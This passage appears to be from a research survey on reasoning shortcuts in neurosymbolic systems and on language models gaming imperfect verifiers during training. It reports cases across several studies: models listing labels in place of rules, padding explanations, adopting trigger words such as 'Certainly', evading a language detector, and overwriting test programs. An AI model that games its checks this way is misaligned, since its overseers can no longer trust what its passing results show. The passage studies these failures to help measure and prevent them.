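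The error appears when someone reuses the network. In their example, an extra rule lets an autonomous ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present. The network reports a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. An engineer could also prove, with a sound verifier, that the original car stops whenever its pedestrian output is on. Since that output never turns on, the proof is valid but gives no assurance about real pedestrians.

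The person who wrote the rule knows what "pedestrian" means, but in the system the word is only the name of one of the network's outputs. Connecting such symbols to the things they stand for is the symbol grounding problem. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues gives the example of a program that adds two digits, where ten of the network's outputs are named for the left digit and ten for the right. The sum is the same in either order, so the trained network may use the outputs named for the left digit to represent the right one.

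### Counting the assignments that fit

The 2023 analysis includes a formula for the number of shortcuts. Let *g* be the true combination of concepts in an input, α(g) the combination the network reports, and β(c) the label that the rules derive from a combination *c*. The network makes no label errors if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that meet this condition and can be represented by the network, minus one for the intended map. The formula assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts implies a single label. It counts only networks that report one definite combination each time. If any such shortcut exists, so do infinitely many others that mix definite answers with different probabilities.

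Marconato and colleagues identify four conditions from this formula: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective, and the network's architecture. In the driving example, reduced to two concepts, an empty road must map to "neither", while each of the three scenes that require stopping can map to any of the three combinations that imply "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps. The table shows what happens when one or more of the conditions change.

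| Set-up | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| One network reads the whole image; all four scenes occur in training | 27 | 26 |
| The same, but different scenes must get different concepts | 6 | 5 |
| The same as the first row, plus training on the ambulance's emergency rule | 4 | 3 |
| Separate detectors, each responding only to its own kind of object | 1 | 0 |
| Separate detectors; pedestrians occur in training only beside red lights | 2 | 1 |

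In the last row, the pedestrian detector can stay off permanently, because the red light beside each pedestrian already makes the car stop. The car will then fail to stop for a pedestrian at a green light. In this case, restricting the architecture does not compensate for the gap in the data.

### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts in the rules themselves, before any training. Their first example has images of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 and two constraints: the readings of the 0-image and the 3-image must add up to 3, and so must the readings of the 1-image and the 2-image. Each image must get a different digit. The 0-image can get any of the four digits, which fixes the reading of the 3-image. The two remaining digits also add up to 3, and they can go to the other two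 images either way round. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid assignments, written here in the order of the images 0, 1, 2, 3:

0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120, 3210.

Only the first is intended, so there are seven shortcuts. If two images could share a digit, 16 assignments would fit.

They find the source of the ambiguity by drawing a constraint graph, in which each image is a point and a line joins two images that appear in the same constraint. Here the graph consists of two separate pairs, and the digits within each pair can swap without affecting the other pair. Giving the network the label for the 0-image leaves two possible assignments, and also giving it the label for the 1-image leaves only the intended one.

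A connected graph can have shortcuts too. Suppose there are three images, and each reading must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The readings 012, 120 and 201 all fit. Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but rotating all three does not, so a test that checks only swaps would miss both shortcuts. Here, knowing one digit determines the other two. Takemura and colleagues leave open which conditions on the rules guarantee a unique assignment.

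Certifying that a set of constraints has no shortcuts is coNP-complete in general, and counting the shortcuts is #P-complete. But on eight standard benchmarks, a logic solver that stopped counting at 10,000 alternatives finished in about half a second or less. With each concept allowed only once, two of the benchmarks had no shortcuts, while two driving benchmarks reached the cap. The driving counts used a handful of artificial examples, and a full training set may rule out many of the alternatives. Removing the shortcuts from one driving benchmark took 21 extra constraints, one for each of the network's outputs, which amounts to fixing every concept by hand.

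### Rules that hold because their condition never does

The rules can also hold trivially. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after removing every label for the digit 6. They replaced those labels with a rule that if an image turned upside down reads as a 9, the original is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never reading a turned image as a 9. The "if" part is then always false, so the rule is always true, and the network need not learn what a 6 looks like.

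Several established systems learned something close to this. Semantic Loss, a method that penalises a network during training for breaking rules, never read a turned 6 as a 9 in testing and recognised none of the upright 6s. DeepProbLog avoided that reading in 93.7 percent of cases and also recognised no 6s. Its accuracy over all ten digits was 87.2 percent, slightly below the 88.4 percent of a plain network trained without the rule. DeepStochLog, which builds its logic from probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7 percent of the 6s, so the failure depends on the training method as well as the rule.

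### Correct labels and wrong concepts in trained networks

In experiments published in 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured labels and concepts separately. They compared DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, the last of which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the systems had to learn digits from sums, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. A system could then mistake an even pair for an odd pair with the same sum, since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both make 12. In MNIST-AddMul, the systems learned from sums, products or both.

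Each cell below gives the label score followed by the concept score. Both are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100. Missed cases and false alarms lower them.

| Task and training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, no remedy | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| EvenOdd, reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| EvenOdd, concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
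| EvenOdd, concept labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| EvenOdd, all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |
| AddMul, sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| AddMul, products only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| AddMul, sums and products | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Without a remedy, two of the three systems got nearly every EvenOdd sum right but almost every digit wrong. A user who saw only the scores for the sums would have no reason to suspect the digit errors.

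They also tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. For some actions, the network predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. The gap between the scores is smaller than with the digits, but here too the rules guaranteed that every prediction was consistent with the safety constraints.

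### What the remedies achieved and cost

*Concept labels* directly reduce the ambiguity. If the training data includes labels for every concept in every possible combination, only the intended map fits. On BDD-OIA, adding concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Someone must also produce accurate labels. Annotators had often marked the concepts relevant to left turns as absent, and the model still learned those concepts poorly. On EvenOdd, concept labels barely helped DeepProbLog or Logic Tensor Networks until the researchers added an entropy term, which rewards using all the digits about equally often. That term is poorly suited to tasks in which some concepts are rare.

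*Joint tasks* were the most successful remedy in the digit experiments. A network that has to get both sums and products right can use only the maps that fit both, and all three systems scored above 98 on concepts. This method needs no digit labels, but it does need a second task that depends on the same concepts and has its own labels. Some ambiguity can also remain, as in the ambulance row of the earlier table, where three shortcuts are left.

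*Reconstruction* requires the network to rebuild the input from its concepts and a description of style. This prevents it from giving two different digits the same name, but not from swapping their names. On EvenOdd, Takemura and colleagues counted 35 shortcuts when digits could share a name and one when they could not. The remaining shortcut only renames digits, so reconstruction cannot exclude it. In the experiments, reconstruction left the concept scores near zero and cut the label score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98.1 to 76.3.

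*Differentiable logic programming*, the method that Takemura and Inoue propose, writes the rules as a matrix, with one column for each logical statement and one for its negation. If a rule has *n* conditions with truth values w₁ to wₙ, the method scores their conjunction as

max(0, w₁ + … + wₙ − (n − 1)).

Two conditions with truth values of 0.9 have a combined score of 0.8, while two with 0.5 have a combined score of 0, so half-true values add little. Every violated rule also produces an error signal that leads back to the outputs involved. On the task with the missing 6s, the method recognised 92.3 percent of the 6s and had an overall accuracy of 96.7 percent. The researchers argue that when values are nearly binary, only correct classification can satisfy the rule. That seems too strong, since a definite "not a 9" also satisfies it, and the trained network still did not classify 77.7 percent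 of the turned images as 9s. The gain was also smaller on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, where the method recognised 42.4 percent of the 6s.

The second experiment, MNIST-Half, distinguishes errors caused by ambiguous rules from failures of training. The networks were trained only on 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums fix 0 and 1, but the images of 2, 3 and 4 can be read as 2, 3 and 4; as 3, 2 and 3; or as 4, 1 and 2. The matrix method read 41.1 percent of digits correctly, roughly what a network would score by getting only the 0s and 1s right. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 fixes the reading of 2, and therefore those of 3 and 4. Accuracy then rose to 68.3 percent, and two more sums brought it to 99.5 percent. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2 percent throughout. Since only one reading fits once 0 + 2 = 2 is added, its low score after that point must come from the training or the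 set-up, not from a reasoning shortcut.

NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training, reached 97.4 percent after the first added sum when its program listed the permitted digit pairs, and 41.1 percent when it used ordinary arithmetic. Listing the pairs can give the network extra information. In the worked example for the matrix method, the rule for a sum of 5 permits only a 2 followed by a 3, which excludes a 3 followed by a 2. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from more specific rules. All these tests used digit images, and the researchers leave open whether the benefit carries over to harder tasks.

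### Whether a more flexible network has more shortcuts

Whether a shortcut is a false acceptance depends on the intended task. If a user needs only the right label on data like the training data, a network with a shortcut is good enough, as Marconato and colleagues stress in their overview. If the intended task includes identifying pedestrians, the checker accepts outputs that fail that task. This happens because the rules don't determine the concepts. Nobody has attacked the logic engine, and every inference it makes is valid. A similar gap lets a checker accept a language model's list of examples in place of an induced rule, or a proof of a formal statement that omits part of the problem.

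A more flexible network can have more shortcuts. If one network can represent every map that another can, plus some others, it has at least as many shortcuts. The overview gives the example of two bits and a label that is 1 when they differ. A network that can map any pair of bits to any other pair has 16 maps that always give the correct label, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network must read each bit separately and in the same way, it has only one shortcut, which flips both bits.

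A theorem by Yang and colleagues, which the overview restates, covers the unrestricted case. If the rules allow several combinations of concepts for an observed label, some network has zero label error and an arbitrarily large concept error, as measured by the logarithmic loss used in training. Wang and colleagues proved a more favourable result for a network that reads each of *k* inputs separately in the same way. Suppose the rules give different labels to *k* copies of one concept and *k* copies of another. As the label error approaches zero, the concept error is then at most a constant times

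(label error)^(1/k).

Addition meets the condition because two 3s and two 4s have different sums, but the two-bit example does not, because two 0s and two 1s both give the label 0. The exponent arises because the condition guarantees a wrong sum only when the network makes the same error on both images in a pair of the same digit. If a network misreads one in a hundred images of some digit as the same wrong digit, and the images in a pair are independent, it makes this double error on only one in ten thousand pairs of that digit. A small label error can therefore accompany a much larger concept error.

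The experiments agree with the theory on architecture. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on two tasks with complete data, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits, and kept 30 near-optimal networks for each system. Between 82.9 and 100 percent of the unrestricted networks had learned a shortcut, compared with none of those whose architecture forced them to treat each concept separately. On EvenOdd, every network had this restriction, but concept scores were still close to zero because so many pairs of digits were missing from the data.

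These comparisons vary the network's structure, not its size or general ability. A larger network with the same structure may have more shortcuts available without learning them more often, because training can settle on any optimum, including the intended one. Greater ability also has an advantage, because a network too simple to tell a pedestrian from a red light cannot learn the intended concepts.

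## Training experiments that change only the checker

To test whether a gap in a checker causes a language model to exploit it, researchers can train two copies of the model on the same tasks with different checkers. If only the copy with the weaker checker starts to produce exploits, the checker is the cause. ImpossibleBench compares finished models on coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating. Such a comparison cannot isolate the checker's effect, because the models also differ in size, data and training method.

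### Rules about trains and lists of trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, ran such an experiment with logic puzzles. The model reads a description of some trains and their cars, and must write a short rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. Their smallest example has two trains with one car each:

| Train | Car | Colour of the car | Direction |
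|---|---|---|---|
| `train0` | `car0` | red | eastbound |
| `train1` | `car1` | blue | westbound |

The intended answer is a rule such as

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

which means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also answer

```
eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).
```

which only repeats the labels. An extensional checker, meaning one that tests only whether the answer gives every train in the task its correct label, accepts both answers. The instructions ask for the pattern in the trains' attributes, so accepting the list is a false acceptance.

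Helff and colleagues detect such lists with a method they call isomorphic perturbation testing. They rename the objects in the task but keep the colours, so that `train0` becomes `t1`, `car0` becomes `c1`, `train1` becomes `t2` and `car1` becomes `c2`. Then they check the same answer again. The rule still works because `t1` has a red car and `t2` does not, but the list fails because it mentions only `train0` and `train1` and so doesn't make `t1` eastbound. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one. The method needs only the final answer, so it works on commercial models whose weights and reasoning are secret.

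Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one of GPT-5's answers, a train was eastbound if it had any of a series of named cars, from `car0_1` to `car10_1`. This only lists the eastbound trains by their cars, and renaming exposes it. But renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list each eastbound train's complete set of attributes, and this list would pass both checks as long as no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions.

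### Shortcuts by model, difficulty and effort

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity, and each model answered every task once. Eight models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts at all. GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20. (The detailed counts in the paper add up to 83, 41 and 459 where its text has 84, 40 and 458.)

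These numbers fit the idea that RLVR teaches shortcuts, but the difference between models with and without RLVR is less clear than it looks. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so its models are only presumed to have had RLVR. GPT-5-nano alone produced about three quarters of all the shortcuts. Two Olmo-3 models, which certainly had RLVR, produced none. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than Olmo-3 32B, produced 13.

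The counts also give the share of wrong answers among those the extensional checker accepts. The table lists this share for the 250 hardest tasks, counting every answer that survives renaming as right.

| Model | Tasks solved with a rule | Shortcuts | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 24% |
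| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |

With more effort, GPT-5-mini solved more than five times as many hard tasks, but its use of shortcuts grew even faster, so the checker protected its user less. Yet GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, hardly used shortcuts. It had opportunities, since it failed to find a rule for about 125 of the hard tasks and must have been able to list some trains. The two models therefore differ in their tendency to use shortcuts. Helff and colleagues suggest that smaller models have a weaker grasp of what the task is, but they did not test this, and OpenAI may have trained the models differently.

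### One model trained with two checkers

The paired training runs avoid these uncertainties. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps each. One copy got its reward from the extensional checker and the other from the isomorphic checker, which tests answers on the renamed task. Everything else was the same. In both runs, they also recorded the reward that the other checker would have given. The maximum reward was 10.

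In the run with the extensional checker, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The extensional reward then kept climbing while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and the extensional reward ended about 3.5 points higher. In the run with the isomorphic checker, the gap between the two rewards stayed near zero throughout.

The extensional checker therefore caused the shortcuts in this set-up. Nobody had put lists of trains into the training data or told the model that lists would pass. Repairing the checker only required renaming some constants before running the same logic engine. But the experiment used one run per checker, one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result carries over to mathematical or causal reasoning, or to larger models.

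### Leaky tests that did little harm

A similar experiment with ordinary program tests had a very different result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Researchers often train models against these tests, although they accept some wrong programs. MBPP+, a related project, adds about a hundred tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a model with the original tests as the reward and another with the additional tests, using the same 250 tasks. Each run lasted 400 steps, and he repeated the comparison with five random seeds. He preregistered the main predictions and the margin for judging them. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and he replicated the experiment with two others of 1 to 1.3 billion parameters.

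The main model's training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the leaky original tests than with the additional tests. But on 292 tasks held out from training, always scored with the additional tests, the copy trained with the original tests did 0.20 points worse than the copy trained with the additional tests. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, well inside the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Both copies improved on the model they started from, so the gap was not small merely because training had no effect.

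Some programs that failed the additional, stricter tests were correct, because those tests have errors too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that earned a reward but failed these tests. Under his rules, 47.6 percent were wrong, with an interval from 36.4 to 60.5 percent. In the other cases, the tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a different convention, or ran out of time or memory. An earlier version of the rules put the share of wrong programs at 68.8 percent. Counting every failure on the stricter tests as a false acceptance can greatly overstate the number of false acceptances.

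Zhang found no sign that training made the problem worse. Programs that passed only the leaky tests made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. Zhang then ran 800 steps with the two replication models and again found no growth, although the test for the Llama model was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. When he sampled the untrained models, their accepted programs contained the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did on 9 of the 11 tasks he examined. He concludes that the tests had selected mistakes the models already made, and that the models had not learned to exploit the tests.

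Training compares outputs within a group, which helps explain this. When right and wrong programs for the same task both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour one over the other. Training favours only wrong programs when every passing program in a group of eight is wrong, which happened in 12 to 14 percent of the groups in which at least one program passed the original tests.

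However, in a secondary result on held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, Zhang's main model did 1.6 points worse after training on the leaky tests. The DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better after training on them, so the effect may not be real.

Zhang also tested whether stronger models could spot such errors by reading the code. Given one right and one wrong program from the small models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank the right one higher about 89 percent of the time. With programs it had written itself, this fell to 62 percent, where guessing would give 50. A second large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did no better on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty seems to lie in the programs and not in DeepSeek's bias towards its own work. These results cover only two large models on one benchmark, but they suggest that reading accepted outputs may become a weaker safeguard as the proposer improves.

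### Why lists spread and wrong programs did not

The two experiments probably had different results because listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each reward for a list makes lists more probable on all later tasks. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is usually useless for the next, and on the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs that Zhang verified were different. The effect on a single task then resembles the idealised KL optimum, in which accepted outputs keep their relative proportions, even though Zhang trained without a KL penalty. But the two studies also differ in model size and task difficulty, and neither isolated the effect of an exploit's reusability.

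### Explanations with too many reasons

The tests in Zhang's study passed some incorrect programs and failed some correct ones, so he needed a long manual audit to determine which programs were correct. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task whose true score a program can compute exactly. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough to check them all. The model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

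A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature from it destroys this property. The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the model cites, using whichever minimal reason fits best. Apart from penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, it is

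2PR / (P + R).

One of the weaker checkers rewards any explanation whose cited features are sufficient. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so this checker cannot detect padding. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. If the three were among the eight, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and the true score is about 0.55, but the checker gives the maximum score.

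Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against weakened versions of it. Before training, they measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from different random seeds.

| Checker used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
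|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rewards sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards the correct decision, ignores reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

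In the first run, the model's score from the sufficiency checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. The number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 with the second seed. The recall checker also led to padding. The checker that looked only at the decision did harm because the model nearly always stated the decision correctly, so all its outputs got the same reward and 137 of the 150 steps taught it nothing.

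Other flawed checkers did no measurable harm. One used an outdated copy of the access rules that lacked a rule, and the model still reached 0.875 and 0.840. Another used a language model to extract the cited features, and the result was 0.865. These checkers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and the training algorithm depends mainly on the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software, two models and various training settings. The loss relative to the exact checker was positive in all ten and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. But it was smaller than in the original runs, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with about 0.22, and none of the explanations they tested explained the difference. Training on 14 real access policies gave no loss distinguishable from zero, because the task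 was so easy that there was little left to learn.

Of these experiments, one further comparison comes closest to changing the proposer's ability while keeping the checker fixed, though it covers only one model at two levels of preparation. Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 to the sufficiency checker when it started training from a score of 0.672. After more preparatory training raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model must be competent enough before the exploit does damage.

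### Training that tolerates errors

Other researchers report that imperfect checkers do little damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with corrupted test results. For each group of programs the model wrote for a task, they reversed all the results with a set probability, counting passed tests as failed and failed tests as passed. They made a new random draw each time the task came up. Without corruption, the model scored 0.890 on validation tasks. The average loss was under 1 point at corruption rates up to 20 percent and about 2 points at 30 percent. From 40 percent on, performance fell sharply. The experiment used only 90 validation tasks and a few seeds, and the confidence interval at 20 percent corruption includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

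The arithmetic behind this tolerance is short. Suppose two programs in a group of four pass every test and two fail every test. After the algorithm subtracts the average and rescales, the good programs get +1 and the bad ones −1. A reversal swaps the signs. With *p* = 0.2, a good program therefore gets on average

0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6,

and a bad one gets −0.6. The push has the right direction and 60 percent of its normal strength. In general the factor is 1 − 2p, which is what the earlier formula for J gives when both error rates are *p*.

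How much checker error training can tolerate depends on how the errors are distributed. When Plesner and colleagues reversed results for individual programs at a rate of 10 percent, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training and 0.891 for reversals of whole groups. An individual reversal can rank one bad program above the good ones, whereas a group reversal either keeps the entire ranking or inverts it. Misreading individual features was also seriously harmful in the access-rule experiment, where an error rate of 15 percent per feature corrupts about 80 percent of explanations.

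Gupta and Joshi, who compare the studies on both sides, list more evidence that training can tolerate incorrect rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30 percent were reversed. The theory in *Rate or Fate?* predicts only slower learning at that rate, so even random errors can do more harm than it predicts.

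### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial errors do not represent persistent blind spots, which a model can learn to trigger. Suppose 1 percent of a model's wrong answers contain some odd phrase, and those are the only wrong answers a checker accepts. The checker accepts 1 percent of wrong answers at first, but all of them if the model learns to use the phrase every time. A checker that accepts a random 1 percent of wrong answers still accepts 1 percent after training.

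Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built one kind of error into an otherwise perfect checker. With a perfect checker, both models went from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent. Moderate random errors in the checker mostly delayed this improvement.

Built-in false acceptances had worse effects. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but its accuracy stopped improving at about 64 percent. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent in clean training. Rewarding this word reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers, because the model wrote a Python program and then made up the program's output,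 in one case giving −33.054 where the right answer was 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues then tried many three-word phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on how often the untrained model used a phrase and on whether answers with it tended to be better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with wrong answers and to a plateau if they went with right ones. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers faded before the model could learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi also note that the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

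A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm to training. Egashira and colleagues first used a checker that accepted answers within a set distance above or below the correct result, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When they changed the checker to accept errors on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but training went worse. They suspect that the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

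Repeatable false rejections were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo3 filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

Using a perfect checker at one step in ten was enough to remove most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so it could still exploit the weak checker.

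### From small models to frontier training

In paired runs, the two copies of the model share their data, starting weights and settings, so a consistent difference between them must come from the checker. The experiments show that a checker with a reusable loophole can cause a model to adopt an exploit. They don't show that GPT-5-mini came to list trains this way, because nobody outside OpenAI can repeat its training with a better checker.

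They also provide little evidence about how often a frontier model would find a loophole by itself. In the arithmetic experiments, the researchers chose triggers that the models could easily produce. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured how much this ease of production matters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against language models acting as judges, some of which accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern, they calculated "exposure" by multiplying the rate at which the model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. Exposure identified the first pattern to be exploited in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in 6.

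Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns to the model's earlier training data to get any exploitation. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained one, and control runs without the added patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. In the main runs, with 256 answers per step, the lowest starting exposure at which the model exploited a pattern was 1.92 accepted exploits per step, or about 0.75 percent of all answers if the judge always accepts the pattern. In three further runs, the model exploited a pattern with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46, but only after it had begun to exploit another one. A small model may therefore look safe with a badly flawed checker because it almost never produces a string that exploits the flaw. A stronger model might produce exploits often enough without help, for instance by reading the test code, or it might be less inclined to try.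 Experiments with planted patterns can't show which is true, because the researchers set the starting rate themselves.

Lyu and colleagues also found that exploitation depended on difficulty. It appeared only on problems that the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and never on those it had solved five to seven times. On a hard problem, an exploit is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. Fewer of the same problems are hard for a better model, so it would exploit the checker less if its tasks stayed the same, but developers tend to give better models harder tasks.

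The null results might not hold with longer training. In the train experiment, the two rewards did not separate until about step 250, so a study that stopped there would have reported no effect. Zhang detected no growth over 400 or 800 steps, but his measurements could have missed a modest rise, especially in the Llama model, and they do not cover the much longer runs that laboratories can do.

The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, few trained one above 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents that use tools on long tasks. When models could overwrite the test program, two of eight learned to do so without any examples of it in their training data. None of the experiments here trained a model against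 a proof assistant. The train puzzles and the leaky tests involve overly weak specifications and checks that cover too few cases, so they provide no evidence on whether training would lead a model to a bug in a proof kernel.

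## Comparisons of stronger and weaker models against the same tests

The paired training runs changed the checker and kept the model the same. To see how well a fixed checker works against proposers of different strength, researchers give the same tests to several finished systems and count how often each one passes without doing the task. The earliest counts come from systems that could barely program.

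### Wrong patches from simple search

Before language models could write code, researchers built generate-and-validate systems to repair programs automatically. Such a system starts with a buggy program and a test suite in which the bug makes at least one test fail. It tries small changes to the program and accepts a patch if every test passes. The best-known system, GenProg, mutates programs and favours variants that pass more tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

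*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examines the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. It also introduces Kali, a system that can only remove functionality.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that really passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
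| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The first two columns differ because some test scripts in the harness checked only that the program exited with code 0, the usual signal for success, and ignored its output. The last two differ because the tests covered too little. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) gives matching counts of bugs whose patches passed but were wrong: 16 for GenProg, 8 for RSRepair and 24 for AE. Between 80 and 89 percent of the acceptances were therefore false.

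Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making the program return or exit early. Some removed features that users wanted, and others introduced buffer overflows. Kali, which cannot write new logic, did at least as well as the other systems. Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite may be good enough for human developers, who know what the program is for, but not for an automatic system that lacks this context.

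They then repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the errors, and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches. This time GenProg found no patches, probably because the changes it could make seldom included a correct fix. The stronger tests had removed the false acceptances, but correct patches required a better proposer, such as Prophet, a later system that learned from successful human patches and correctly fixed 14 of the 105 bugs.

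### Coding tasks with no honest solution

With language models, it is harder to tell whether a program that passes is right, and judging thousands of them by hand takes a lot of work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests so that no correct program can pass. One task is to count the integers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range from 10 to 20 and *k* = 3, only 12 and 18 qualify, so the answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. In this "one-off" version, the altered test replaces the original. The "conflicting" version includes both tests, so no ordinary function can pass.

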